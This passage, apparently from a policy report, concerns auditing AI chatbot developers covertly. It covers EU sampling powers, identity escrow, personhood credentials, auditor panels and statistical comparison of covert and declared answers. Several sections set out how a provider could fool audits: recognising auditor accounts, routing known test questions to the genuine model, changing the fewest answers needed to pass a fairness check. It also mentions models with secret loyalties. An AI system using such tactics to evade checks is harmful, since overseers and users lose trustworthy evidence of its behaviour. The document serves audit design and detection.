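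An authority can also act through a designated body, such as a consumer organisation, if national law allows it and the other authorities involved agree that the body would do the job at least as well. The Commission's 2024 review of the regulation, also on EU Monitor, lists problems including uneven enforcement capacity between countries and difficulty dealing with traders outside the Union. Both problems matter here because the developers of the most widely used chatbots are American.

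### Samples under product law

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers goods such as toys and machinery. Article 14 lets market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, acquire samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. Authorities must use these powers proportionately, and each member state decides whether they can act on their own authority or need a court's approval first. They can use evidence from another member state without further formalities, so one investigation could combine answers from Finnish and Portuguese accounts.

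The AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, extends these powers to software. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, treats every AI system within the Act's scope as a product and allows authorities to take samples remotely. For a chatbot, this presumably means opening an account and asking questions.

Which authority may do this depends on who built the system. Under EU amendments that took effect in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). These should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Its new powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

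National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a tutoring app that runs on another company's model. Financial supervisors usually oversee high-risk systems at banks, and data protection authorities usually oversee those that police and border forces use.

All of them may take samples only to find breaches of the relevant law. The AI Act doesn't mention secret loyalties, although a loyalty that led a model to manipulate users into serious harm might breach the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. A regulator who suspected a milder loyalty might have no legal basis for going undercover.

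### When the AI Office has to announce itself

The European Union's amendments give the AI Office the same sampling power as national authorities and let it use that power before it opens an investigation. Once it opens one, it must notify the developer, who will then expect tests even without knowing which accounts they will come from. The AI Office should therefore collect its most important answers before opening an investigation.

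One rule may weaken this power. When the AI Office inspects a provider, even remotely, it must tell the provider the subject and purpose of the inspection. The rule refers to a provision on remote work that also covers sampling, so a provider could argue that officials must announce their samples too. They probably don't have to, because the rule lists the powers to inspect products and enter premises but omits the power to take samples. A duty to announce would also make a cover identity pointless. The AI Office has had these powers for only about two months, so the courts have had little chance to settle the question.

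Auditor accounts are unlikely to stay secret after a successful case. A company that the AI Office accuses of a breach may see the case file, except for confidential and internal documents, and the Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove the breach. That will probably include some of the auditors' conversations, which would let the company identify the accounts, so the Office should not use those accounts again.

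A more immediate problem is that neither regulation explains how an official using an assumed name should pass an identity check. If the developer asks for a passport and a selfie, the official needs documents that only national law could authorise. Without them, the authority can test the service only through accounts that require no identity check.

### Announced access to models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models differently from the systems built on them. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model through an API or by examining its source code, but the Office must ask the developer for access and state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The article does not provide for evaluators to use a cover identity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can conduct these evaluations when the developer's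 answers to earlier information requests are insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Developers that refuse access face fines.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and the servers that host the model. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This would help keep the evaluators' questions secret, but the developer would switch off the logs itself and would still know who was asking. The developer will also know the names of any outside experts, because it may comment on their independence.

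The AI Office can therefore test a chatbot under a cover identity, but it has to announce itself before it examines the model underneath.

### How a French regulator uses mystery shoppers

Financial regulators have long sent people to pose as customers. France's financial markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), has done so since 2010. The AMF's *2024 Mobile Path Mystery Shopping Visits* (2025) describes a campaign covering 14 investment apps. The research company Ipsos trained the shoppers using a briefing the AMF wrote, and they all followed the same scenario between November 2024 and January 2025. Each app received one visit, from someone who was not already a customer.

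The shoppers opened a securities account and bought one unit of a fund of European shares, for between €50 and €150. On the six apps that offered fractional shares, they also ordered one. They took a screenshot of every step and forwarded every document, email and notification to the AMF.

Some apps checked new customers by scanning the chip in an identity document or by recognising their face on video. The AMF required its shoppers to actually be a certain age and mentions no false papers, so they presumably passed these checks under their real identities. They were genuine customers who invested small amounts of real money, and the apps had little reason to single them out.

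The visits revealed practices that customers might never have reported. Some apps presented a derivative, a contract whose value depends on another asset, as if it were a fund or a share. Two asked nothing about the customer's knowledge or experience of investing. One sent 20 push notifications in 20 days, 14 of them marketing.

The AMF's *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches* reports a later campaign in which shoppers made 145 visits to 11 banks between September 2025 and February 2026. Some posed as cautious investors and others as investors willing to take risks. Advisers explained the fees on share accounts at only 29% of visits by cautious shoppers and 36% of visits by the others. Only 9% of cautious shoppers received documents such as the product's key information sheet, down from 23% in 2022.

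Most shoppers only asked for advice, but some opened an account and invested. The banks treated those shoppers better because the legal duties then applied in full, but the treatment still fell short of what the rules require. AI auditors who test only free trials face a similar problem, since paying users may receive something different for ordinary reasons.

One visit to each app is enough to see how it normally works, but not to find rare behaviour. If an app misled one customer in ten, a single visit would have a 90% chance of missing it. The banks received about 13 visits each on average, which would reduce that chance to about 25%. The German regulator BaFin called the results from its own sample of six "at best a snapshot". A larger exercise, coordinated by the European Banking Authority, included 50 visits in person and 90 online. According to Finextra, the exercise found firms adding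 bank fees to a loan without the customer's explicit consent.

The AMF said its app visits were not a supervision exercise, and it met each bank after the branch visits to discuss the results. This kind of mystery shopping is a good way to learn how companies treat customers. An authority that wants evidence for a fine can rely more safely on a test purchase made under a statute.

### A verifier that keeps the name

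Private auditors cannot use a statutory cover identity, but a third party could hold their real identity in escrow and release it only if agreed conditions are met.

The auditor would show a passport to the verifier and accept responsibility for misuse of the account. The verifier would then issue a code that works for one account with one developer. When the auditor entered the code, the developer would ask the verifier whether it was valid and learn only that a real adult had passed the check, was not under sanctions, and had no other account there. The verifier would keep the record that links the code to the auditor's name.

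If an outside company verifies auditors, its contract has to deny the developer access to their names. Using an outside company does not ensure this by itself, since Anthropic can view the records that Persona holds for it. Someone other than the developer should appoint the verifier and be able to dismiss it. A verifier that gets most of its income from one developer also has a reason to tell that developer who holds an account when asked.

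A court order should be enough for the verifier to disclose an auditor's name, as should strong evidence of a serious crime that an independent reviewer has accepted. A breach of the terms of service should not be enough, because a developer that suspected an audit could then accuse the account of automated use and get the auditor's name. The verifier could encrypt each name so that decrypting it requires both its own key and one held by an ombudsman. It should also warn account holders before disclosing their names, so that they can object, unless a court forbids the warning.

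European law already uses a comparable arrangement for other secrets. Under the European Commission's rules on fines for model developers, a company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted case file but may not share its contents with the company.

Escrow also needs many ordinary users. If 200 auditors and 100 privacy-minded customers used a verifier, two-thirds of the accounts with its codes would belong to auditors. With 50,000 ordinary customers, the share would fall to about 1 in 250. The developer would therefore have to offer escrow to everyone as a normal way to sign up, and no developer has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

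Relying on escrow may also be unlawful where a statute requires the company itself to know its customers' names. European money-laundering rules, for instance, let a bank rely on another firm's identity check, but the bank must still obtain the customer's details. Most AI developers' identity checks are company policy, so the developers could choose to accept escrow. The verifier would then hold a list of auditors' names that thieves, and perhaps several developers, would want to obtain.

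### Proving that an account holder is one real person

A verifier always knows which person holds which account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding this with a digital credential that shows a service that its user is a real person, without showing who. The two central requirements are that each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and that the person appears at each service under a separate pseudonym, which the issuer and the services cannot connect even if they share their records.

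There are several ways to build such a system. In one of them, Ines Moreau, the lecturer in the earlier example, would get and use a credential as follows:

1. Moreau shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office, which confirms that she does not already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, s, and calculates a public key from it. The issuer adds the key to a published list. Nobody can work backwards from the key to s.
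3. When she signs up for a chatbot, her phone combines s with the service's name, v, to calculate a pseudonym, P = F(s, v). The function F always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can recover s from P.
4. The phone sends P with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the sender knows a secret number that produces both P and one of the keys on the list.
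5. The chatbot's developer checks the proof. It learns that P belongs to someone on the list, but not to whom.

If Moreau tries to open a second account with the same developer, her phone produces the same P, so the developer can refuse her. With another developer, v is different, so P is different too. The issuer knows Moreau's name and public key, and the developer knows P, but without s they cannot link P to her.

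An audit of 200 accounts would still need 200 people. If a developer recognised Moreau's pseudonym as an auditor's, it would also recognise her after she closed her account and opened another with the same credential. The credential hides only what the identity check would have revealed, so if she pays with a card in her own name, the developer can search for that name. As with escrow, the credential protects auditors only if many other customers use it.

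The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so if a developer accepts five issuers, one person might open five accounts. People could also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that some people may be unable to get a credential and that issuers could gain too much power. A developer that controlled an issuer could add invented people to the issuer's list or refuse to enrol known critics.

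### The European identity wallet

The closest thing to this in Europe is the digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official documents and lets people show only selected facts from them, such as being over 18. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026. As of October 2026, an auditor cannot yet assume that people in every country have one. Wallets are voluntary and free for individuals.

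The regulation is promising for auditors because a service that accepts the wallet may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user. Very large online platforms must accept the wallet when a user asks to log in with it, but the regulation places no such general duty on other AI services.

The wallet is still not a personhood credential. Its pseudonyms rely on passkeys, the cryptographic keys that many websites now accept instead of passwords. One person can create several pseudonyms for the same site, so a pseudonym alone doesn't show that its holder has only one account. The standard document formats also carry a fixed signature, so two services that receive the same copy can compare signatures and discover that they share a customer. Issuers can reduce this risk by supplying single-use copies, but an issuer that kept a record of them could still work with a service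 to identify the user. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve this, and the regulation's preamble encourages them, but the standard formats don't rely on them.

### A panel of people under their own names

A panel of ordinary customers needs no new law or technology, and it satisfies KYC rules. If a nurse opens an account, shows her own passport, pays with her own card and uses the service herself, the developer knows who its customer is. Her panel membership concerns how she uses the account, which a standard identity check does not cover. If a form requires her to state the account's purpose, she has to answer truthfully or leave the study. Legal protection for private researchers who break a developer's terms of service remains unsettled.

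The developer knows who every panel member is but not that they belong to a panel, so the membership list becomes the most sensitive document in the audit. Identity checks make a leak worse because they guarantee that the names on the accounts are real. If a list of 200 names leaked and four other customers shared each name, 1,000 accounts would match. The developer could give clean answers to all of them and affect only 0.01% of its 10 million customers. If the list also contained dates of birth, the developer could narrow the matches to little more than the 200 members.

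The organiser should encrypt the list of names, keep it apart from the answers, and record who opens it. Hashing the names, which means scrambling them with a standard one-way function, would not protect them, because the developer could hash all its customers' names and look for matches. Payment records need the same care, since 200 bank transfers marked "AI study" would reveal the same names.

Answers the panel saved before a leak are still usable if the organiser can prove when they were collected. But the developer could read the members' past conversations to learn the audit's questions. Members might also worry about how the company will treat them, particularly if they use the service for work. The organiser should tell members about the leak at once and let them leave the panel.

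Several organisations can limit the damage from a leak if each keeps only its own members' names. If four groups recruit 50 people each and one list leaks before the study begins, 150 accounts remain unexposed. With 15 probes each, those accounts would have an 89% chance of revealing a behaviour that appears in one session in 1,000, compared with 95% for the full 200. This assumes that the leaked list doesn't help identify members of the other three groups.

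If the list is kept secret, readers of the published audit cannot check that the panel existed. A notary or another independent body could examine the list, speak to a random selection of members and certify that they are real and distinct people, without publishing their names. This uses escrow to reassure readers and does not require the developer's agreement.

For a private auditor in 2026, a panel is the best of the four options, because the others depend on a legal power the auditor lacks or on systems that developers do not yet accept. A consumer authority could also use a panel, by instructing a consumer organisation to recruit participants from its own members. The authority would have legal backing for the investigation, and nobody would need a false name.

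## Comparing covert answers with declared ones

Some auditors have declared access as well as ordinary accounts, perhaps because a law requires the developer to provide it. They can ask the same questions through both and compare the answers. If the developer gives known auditors special treatment, the two sets of answers should differ. But an AI service's answers also vary for many other reasons, and the two sets will match if the developer has recognised the ordinary accounts too.

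### Sending matched questions

In the simplest design, an auditor sends each question once through a covert account and once through the declared channel, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the declared channel is an API endpoint, the covert account should also be an API account, not a chat app account. Both sides should use the same model name, settings and language, and start each question in a new conversation with memory off.

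If an auditor asks the same question both covertly and openly, the developer can find the covert accounts by searching its logs for customers who sent that question. The auditor should therefore collect and save the covert answers before asking openly, although the developer may recognise those accounts from then on.

A long wait between the two rounds makes it more likely that the developer will change the model, so a gap of a day or two is a reasonable compromise. The auditor can also write several versions of each question and assign them to the channels at random, so that the two channels never get the same wording and the effect of wording averages out over the whole audit. This lowers the risk that the developer will link the accounts, but a developer can still search for questions with similar meanings. Auditors who want to keep their accounts for another year should reword their questions,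 but identical questions give a cleaner comparison and can be used when the accounts are about to be retired.

### Testing whether the answers differ

Suppose the model recommends a certain company in 36 of 300 covert answers (12%) and 15 of 300 declared ones (5%). The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap. The auditor pools all 600 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 300, records the difference in recommendation rates, and repeats the split several thousand times. A gap of seven points or more appears in about 3 of every 1,000 splits, so chance is a poor explanation.

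Comparing the rates of a rare behaviour in covert and declared answers is much harder than spotting the behaviour. If it appears in one session in 1,000, an auditor might see it three times in 3,000 covert answers and never in 3,000 declared ones. Even if the two channels behaved identically, all three cases would fall in the same group a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the channels differ.

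A permutation test can also compare whole texts, if the auditor has a measure of how alike two answers are. One such measure counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The auditor then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within the covert answers + average similarity within the declared answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

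If both sets come from the same source, answers from different channels are as similar as answers from the same channel, and the result is close to zero. The auditor again splits the answers into random groups to see how large a result could arise by chance.

A text comparison can detect differences the auditor did not think to look for, but it also detects trivial ones, such as a new habit of ending with a question. Auditors testing for favouritism should therefore decide in advance which behaviour to count and use the text comparison as a secondary check.

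### What a difference or a match means

If the answers differ and the auditor can rule out chance and innocent causes, the developer has probably recognised the declared auditor and served it differently. The difference is also good evidence that the developer either did not recognise all the covert accounts or did not act on recognising them, since they did not receive the special treatment.

A match between covert and declared answers is harder to interpret than a mismatch. The developer may be honest, it may have recognised the covert accounts as well as the declared ones, or the questions may have missed the behaviour it was hiding. A match should reassure an auditor more when the covert accounts blend in well with ordinary users.

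Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer gives known auditors special answers. Comparing covert answers with declared ones detects this 90% of the time if the developer hasn't recognised the covert accounts, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that a dishonest developer has recognised all the covert accounts, finding no difference between the answers lowers the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 4%. If that chance is 90%, the estimate falls only to about 9%.

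With the 30% figure, a difference raises the suspicion to about 59%, because false alarms from honest developers are almost as common as true alarms. A second difference on fresh questions would raise it to about 96%. Repeating the test helps rule out chance, but a lasting innocent cause would produce a difference both times.

### How few answers a platform has to change

The comparison is easiest when the developer gives the auditor an entirely different model. A developer that changes only the answers that matter is much harder to catch. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* calculates the smallest number of answers that would need to change when a platform makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups.

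Suppose an auditor sends 200 queries about men and 200 about women, and allows a gap of five percentage points between their acceptance rates. The real system accepts 112 men (56%) and 100 women (50%), so the gap is six points and the platform fails. By changing two women's refusals to acceptances, it raises the women's rate to 51% and passes. In general, the platform needs at least this many changes:

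m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

Here d is the real gap, ε is the gap the auditor allows, and n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. Hiding an excess of 0.01 therefore takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes.

The auditor can try to catch such changes with canary queries, whose true answers it already knows. The paper suggests getting these from paid human labellers or from the company's public API. If the platform changes m of n answers and the audit contains k canaries, the chance of detection is:

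1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The factor q is the chance that the platform can't tell a canary from the other queries, and so can't single it out to leave its answer unchanged. If the platform changes 2 of 400 answers and there are 40 canaries, the auditor detects the manipulation 18% of the time when q is 1 and 9.5% of the time when q is 0.5.

Adding more canaries helps little. Even if the platform recognised none of them, the auditor would need about 311 canaries among the 400 queries for a 95% chance that at least one of the two changed answers was to a canary. An auditor who already knew the true answers to that many queries would have little need for the declared channel.

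Canaries work far better against a company that substitutes a whole model. If the substitute disagrees with the customers' model on 10% of questions, 40 canaries detect the substitution 98.5% of the time when q is 1 and 87% when q is 0.5.

When canaries come from covert accounts, q depends on whether the developer recognises those accounts. A developer that finds the same question in a suspected auditor's history can guess that it is a canary and answer it honestly. If the developer had already recognised the account when the question first arrived, the answer the auditor takes to be true may be false, and the canary will match the declared answer.

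The formula also assumes that each question has one fixed answer. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one mismatch does not prove that the service treats the two channels differently. The auditor has to ask each canary question several times through both channels and compare how often each answer appears.

### The blindness threshold

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues approach the same problem by asking how much a platform must manipulate its answers before an auditor with only one channel can't detect the manipulation. In their model, the platform turns some share of one group's refusals into acceptances, and it appears fair once that share reaches a threshold.

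Suppose a platform accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, and the law requires the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. To pass the audit, the platform must appear to accept at least 40% of women. It refuses 88 of every 100 women, so it must pretend to accept at least 28 of those 88, or about 32%. If it pretends to accept fewer, the audit catches the unfairness.

The paper's simulation, which used census data on income, had the same real ratio as this example, 0.24, and the same threshold, 32%. The paper's general formula should not be used as printed, because its denominator is negative for every possible acceptance rate.

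With the second channel, the auditor can again detect the deception. Matching the two sources may produce errors, for instance when the auditor must guess a person's gender from their first name. In the simulation, this guess was right 94.2% of the time. Among 127 cross-checked answers, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time, so the auditor can treat 13 or more as a sign of manipulation. According to the paper, cross-checking 127 of 750 queries detected manipulation at the threshold 70% of the time, and cross-checking about 340 detected it essentially every time.

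The auditor has to estimate the rate of innocent mismatches independently. If the platform supplied the figure, it could claim a rate high enough to hide its own manipulation from the test. An auditor of an AI service likewise should not simply accept a developer's statement that some percentage of its answers normally differ between accounts.

### Hiding which questions count

The two-answer trick works because the platform knows which questions the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* also proposes a protocol that hides those questions in a larger set.

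First, the auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000. The company answers all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest of the table. The auditor can later use the digest to check that the company has not altered the table.

The auditor then picks 400 questions at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the wanted answer and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies its table by this list, which it cannot read. The result is also encrypted, and the auditor decrypts it to get only the wanted answer. In the paper's tests, each retrieval from an eight-gigabyte table took under four seconds.

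The company never learns which 400 questions counted, so it has to make the whole table look fair. In the earlier example, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women among the candidates, ten changes would bring the gap down to five points. But the gap in the random 400 would vary around that figure, so the company would pass only about half the time. To be safe, it could remove the entire six-point gap, but that would take 60 changes, or 3% of the table. Forty unrecognised canaries would then reveal the manipulation about 70% of the time, compared with 18% for ten changes.

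This extra protection comes from the company wanting a safety margin. Ten changes in 2,000 are the same proportion as two in 400, so a company willing to gamble is no more likely to change a canary than before.

The paper calculates the effect on three real data sets, assuming that a company wants to hide half of its gap and that q is 0.8. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90% for racial disparities in criminal risk scores, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a hate-speech data set, where the smallest group makes up 8% of cases. The chance roughly doubles in most settings. The reported numbers of changes match the numbers needed to remove the whole gap instead of half, so the doubling largely results from how the calculation set the permitted gap.

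The protocol requires the company to answer the large set, produce the digest and run the retrieval software. A regulator with legal powers could compel this, but a journalist could not. The paper calls the protocol a proof of concept and acknowledges that a company can still manipulate its answers to the whole candidate set, because it knows every question in it. A chatbot developer could give all 2,000 questions to a clean model, and hiding which ones the auditor had selected would make no difference. To discover this, the auditor would still need true answers from outside the protocol, and for a chatbot the natural source is customers' accounts that the developer has not recognised as part of the audit.

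### Audits that look for a substituted model

Researchers already compare AI services to find out whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Their results show how well such comparisons work in practice.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested several detection methods on models whose identity the researchers knew. The hardest substitutes to detect were quantised models, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely and cost less to run. Classifiers trained on 10,000 text samples per model version told compressed copies from originals with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time.

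Asking a model for its name did not help identify it either, because models usually gave only the family or developer, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else. Compressing a model barely changed its exam scores. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a compressed copy scored 77.8%.

The MMD test did better with large models, but mixing in answers from the original model weakened it. When the compressed copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. A company could therefore save some money by substituting the copy occasionally, with little risk that this test would detect it.

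The paper also describes how a provider could evade tests that use known questions. The provider would compare each request with a list of published test questions, using exact text or similarity of meaning, then send matches to the genuine model and all other requests to the cheaper one. Like Meta's clean-up of expected searches, this works no matter who sends the question.

Stronger checks need help from the provider. Some APIs report the probability the model gave to each token. These probabilities reveal far more than the text, but the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to compare them with, and Anthropic's API did not report them in March 2025. Special hardware can also certify which model is running, but the provider has to install it. In one test with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced throughput by less than 3%.

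In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and compared 24 endpoints from three of the services with the developers' official APIs. They did not contact the resellers during the audit because doing so might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from its replies to a fixed set of questions. Three more were identified as the right model but still differed from it substantially. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

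The choice of questions had a large effect on the results. The researchers also tested statistically whether each endpoint's answers came from the same distribution as the official ones. The test rejected 11 of the 24 endpoints on competition maths problems and 16 on graduate science questions. In a trial with known models, this test missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest endpoints. Fingerprinting missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in answers does not establish what caused it, and that even a fingerprint match is evidence of the model's identity rather than proof.

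Fixed fingerprinting questions are easy for a provider to recognise. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, replaced them with obscure factual questions that an auditor can generate afresh for each audit. The useful questions lie at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, but other models often give a different one. The auditor first measures how often the official model's answers differ from its earlier ones, then tests whether the suspect endpoint's answers differ from those earlier answers significantly more often.

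This method detected all 155 substitutions with a cheaper or similarly priced model, and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest endpoints. It still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt, the temperature setting (which controls how random the answers are) and other details. Under the same changes, the distribution test wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 29 of 30 trials. Zhang and colleagues found a much lower false-alarm rate for that test, presumably because their settings were closely matched, so auditors who use it need to match their channels very carefully.

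In the field, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the method flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

In these studies, only the reseller was under suspicion, so the official API could serve as a trusted reference. An auditor who suspects the developer has no such reference, because the developer controls both channels. Fingerprints may also miss the substitution that matters most in a secret loyalty case, which is a clean copy of the model trained in the same way except for the loyalty. That copy would probably know the same facts and make the same mistakes, so the auditor would have to compare the suspicious behaviour itself.

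### Differences with innocent causes

Each common innocent cause of a difference leaves its own pattern:

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Small gaps with no consistent direction | Repeat the questions and run a permutation test |
| Staged release | Accounts change at different dates | Record dates and model names, and repeat after the release is complete |
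| Plan tier | The gap follows the subscription | Compare accounts on the same plan |
| Regional rules | The gap follows the country | Compare accounts within one country |
| Fault | The gap starts and stops suddenly, and affects unrelated customers | Test every day, and look for public reports of problems |

It helps to compare the covert accounts with one another before comparing them with the declared channel, because this gives the auditor an independent estimate of ordinary variation. If two randomly chosen halves of the covert accounts often differ by five points, a five-point gap between the channels is weak evidence that the service treats them differently.

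The strongest check changes only what the developer knows. Suppose an auditor has 40 covert accounts, picks 20 at random, and tells the developer that those 20 belong to an audit. All 40 then send another round of probes. Because the auditor picked the accounts at random, plans, countries and account ages should be similar in both groups, and a fault or new release should affect both. If the recommendation rate falls from 12% to 5% in the declared accounts and stays at 12% in the others, the announcement is by far the best explanation for the drop.

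This experiment should come at the end of an audit, because declaring 20 accounts may help the developer find the other 20. If it did, both groups would receive the special answers and the gap between them would disappear. A clear gap is strong evidence that the developer serves auditors differently, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of honesty.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In August 2025 many people complained that Claude's answers had become worse, while others noticed nothing. An auditor comparing accounts at the time could easily have suspected Anthropic of serving them differently. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published the following month, Anthropic blamed three faults.

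The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration. Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which made the first fault worse. According to InfoQ (2025), that fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

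One of the other two faults corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other, a compiler error, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Symptoms also varied with the platform customers used to access Claude.

At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, an account that sent 15 independent probes would have had an 11% chance of receiving at least one misrouted answer. In the worst hour, that chance would have been 93%. A larger audit would have been more likely to detect the fault. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answered 90% of the audit's questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong servers. During the worst hour, the covert accounts would have scored about 85% on average. If the fault had not affected the declared channel, which would then have scored 90%, chance could have explained the gap with 300 answers on each side, but not with 1,000. At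 the earlier rate of 0.8%, the gap would have been a quarter of a point, far too small to detect.

The dates of the answers would have been the best clue. An auditor who tested daily would have seen the gap grow after 29 August and shrink once Anthropic fixed the faults. Comparing the covert accounts with each other would also have shown problems in some of them. An auditor who collected every answer on 31 August would have had neither clue.

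Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this from the published account, but three separate faults explain the scattered complaints well, and Anthropic had little obvious reason to make answers worse for a random selection of customers. The company also admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. A developer may therefore sincerely tell an auditor that nothing has changed and still be wrong.

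### Testing the cover itself

A match between covert and declared answers means little if the developer has recognised the covert accounts, so an auditor needs evidence of how well they blend in. One way to get it is to mix the histories of, say, 50 auditor accounts with those of 50 ordinary customers who have agreed to take part, remove the names, and ask a separate team to pick out the 50 auditor accounts.

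Guessing would find 25 auditors on average. If the team finds 35, it has caught 70% of the auditors and wrongly picked 30% of the customers. Guessing would almost never do that well, so the total variation distance between the two groups is probably large. The team should then explain what gave the accounts away. After the auditor fixes those problems, a new team should repeat the test, because the first one has learned what to look for.

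The test is only useful if the team has a realistic chance of success. The team should get labelled examples from the auditor's past projects and everything the auditor can lawfully collect about each account, including sign-up dates, plans, times of use and full conversations. As with grading answers, the team must not use the service under audit for the analysis. Volunteers should be able to remove any of their conversations that they don't want strangers to read.

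If the team finds only 28 of the 50, it could easily be guessing, but it could also be able to flag auditors about 30 percentage points more often than customers. A test with 100 accounts is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

A test of this size also can't measure error rates as low as a developer would want. A developer with 10 million customers might use a classifier that catches 20% of auditors and wrongly flags only 0.1% of customers. With 50 ordinary accounts, one mistake is an error rate of 2%. To show that a method wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of customers, the team would need to test it on about 3,000 ordinary histories without a mistake.

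Even after a larger test, the developer would have far more data, including the records of millions of people who would never volunteer for a study. It may easily detect a signal among 10 million histories that is invisible among 100. For example, it might notice that 50 recruits all started using the service more on the same Monday. That pattern would not stand out in a file that contains only the recruits' conversations if the auditor had removed the dates to protect their privacy.
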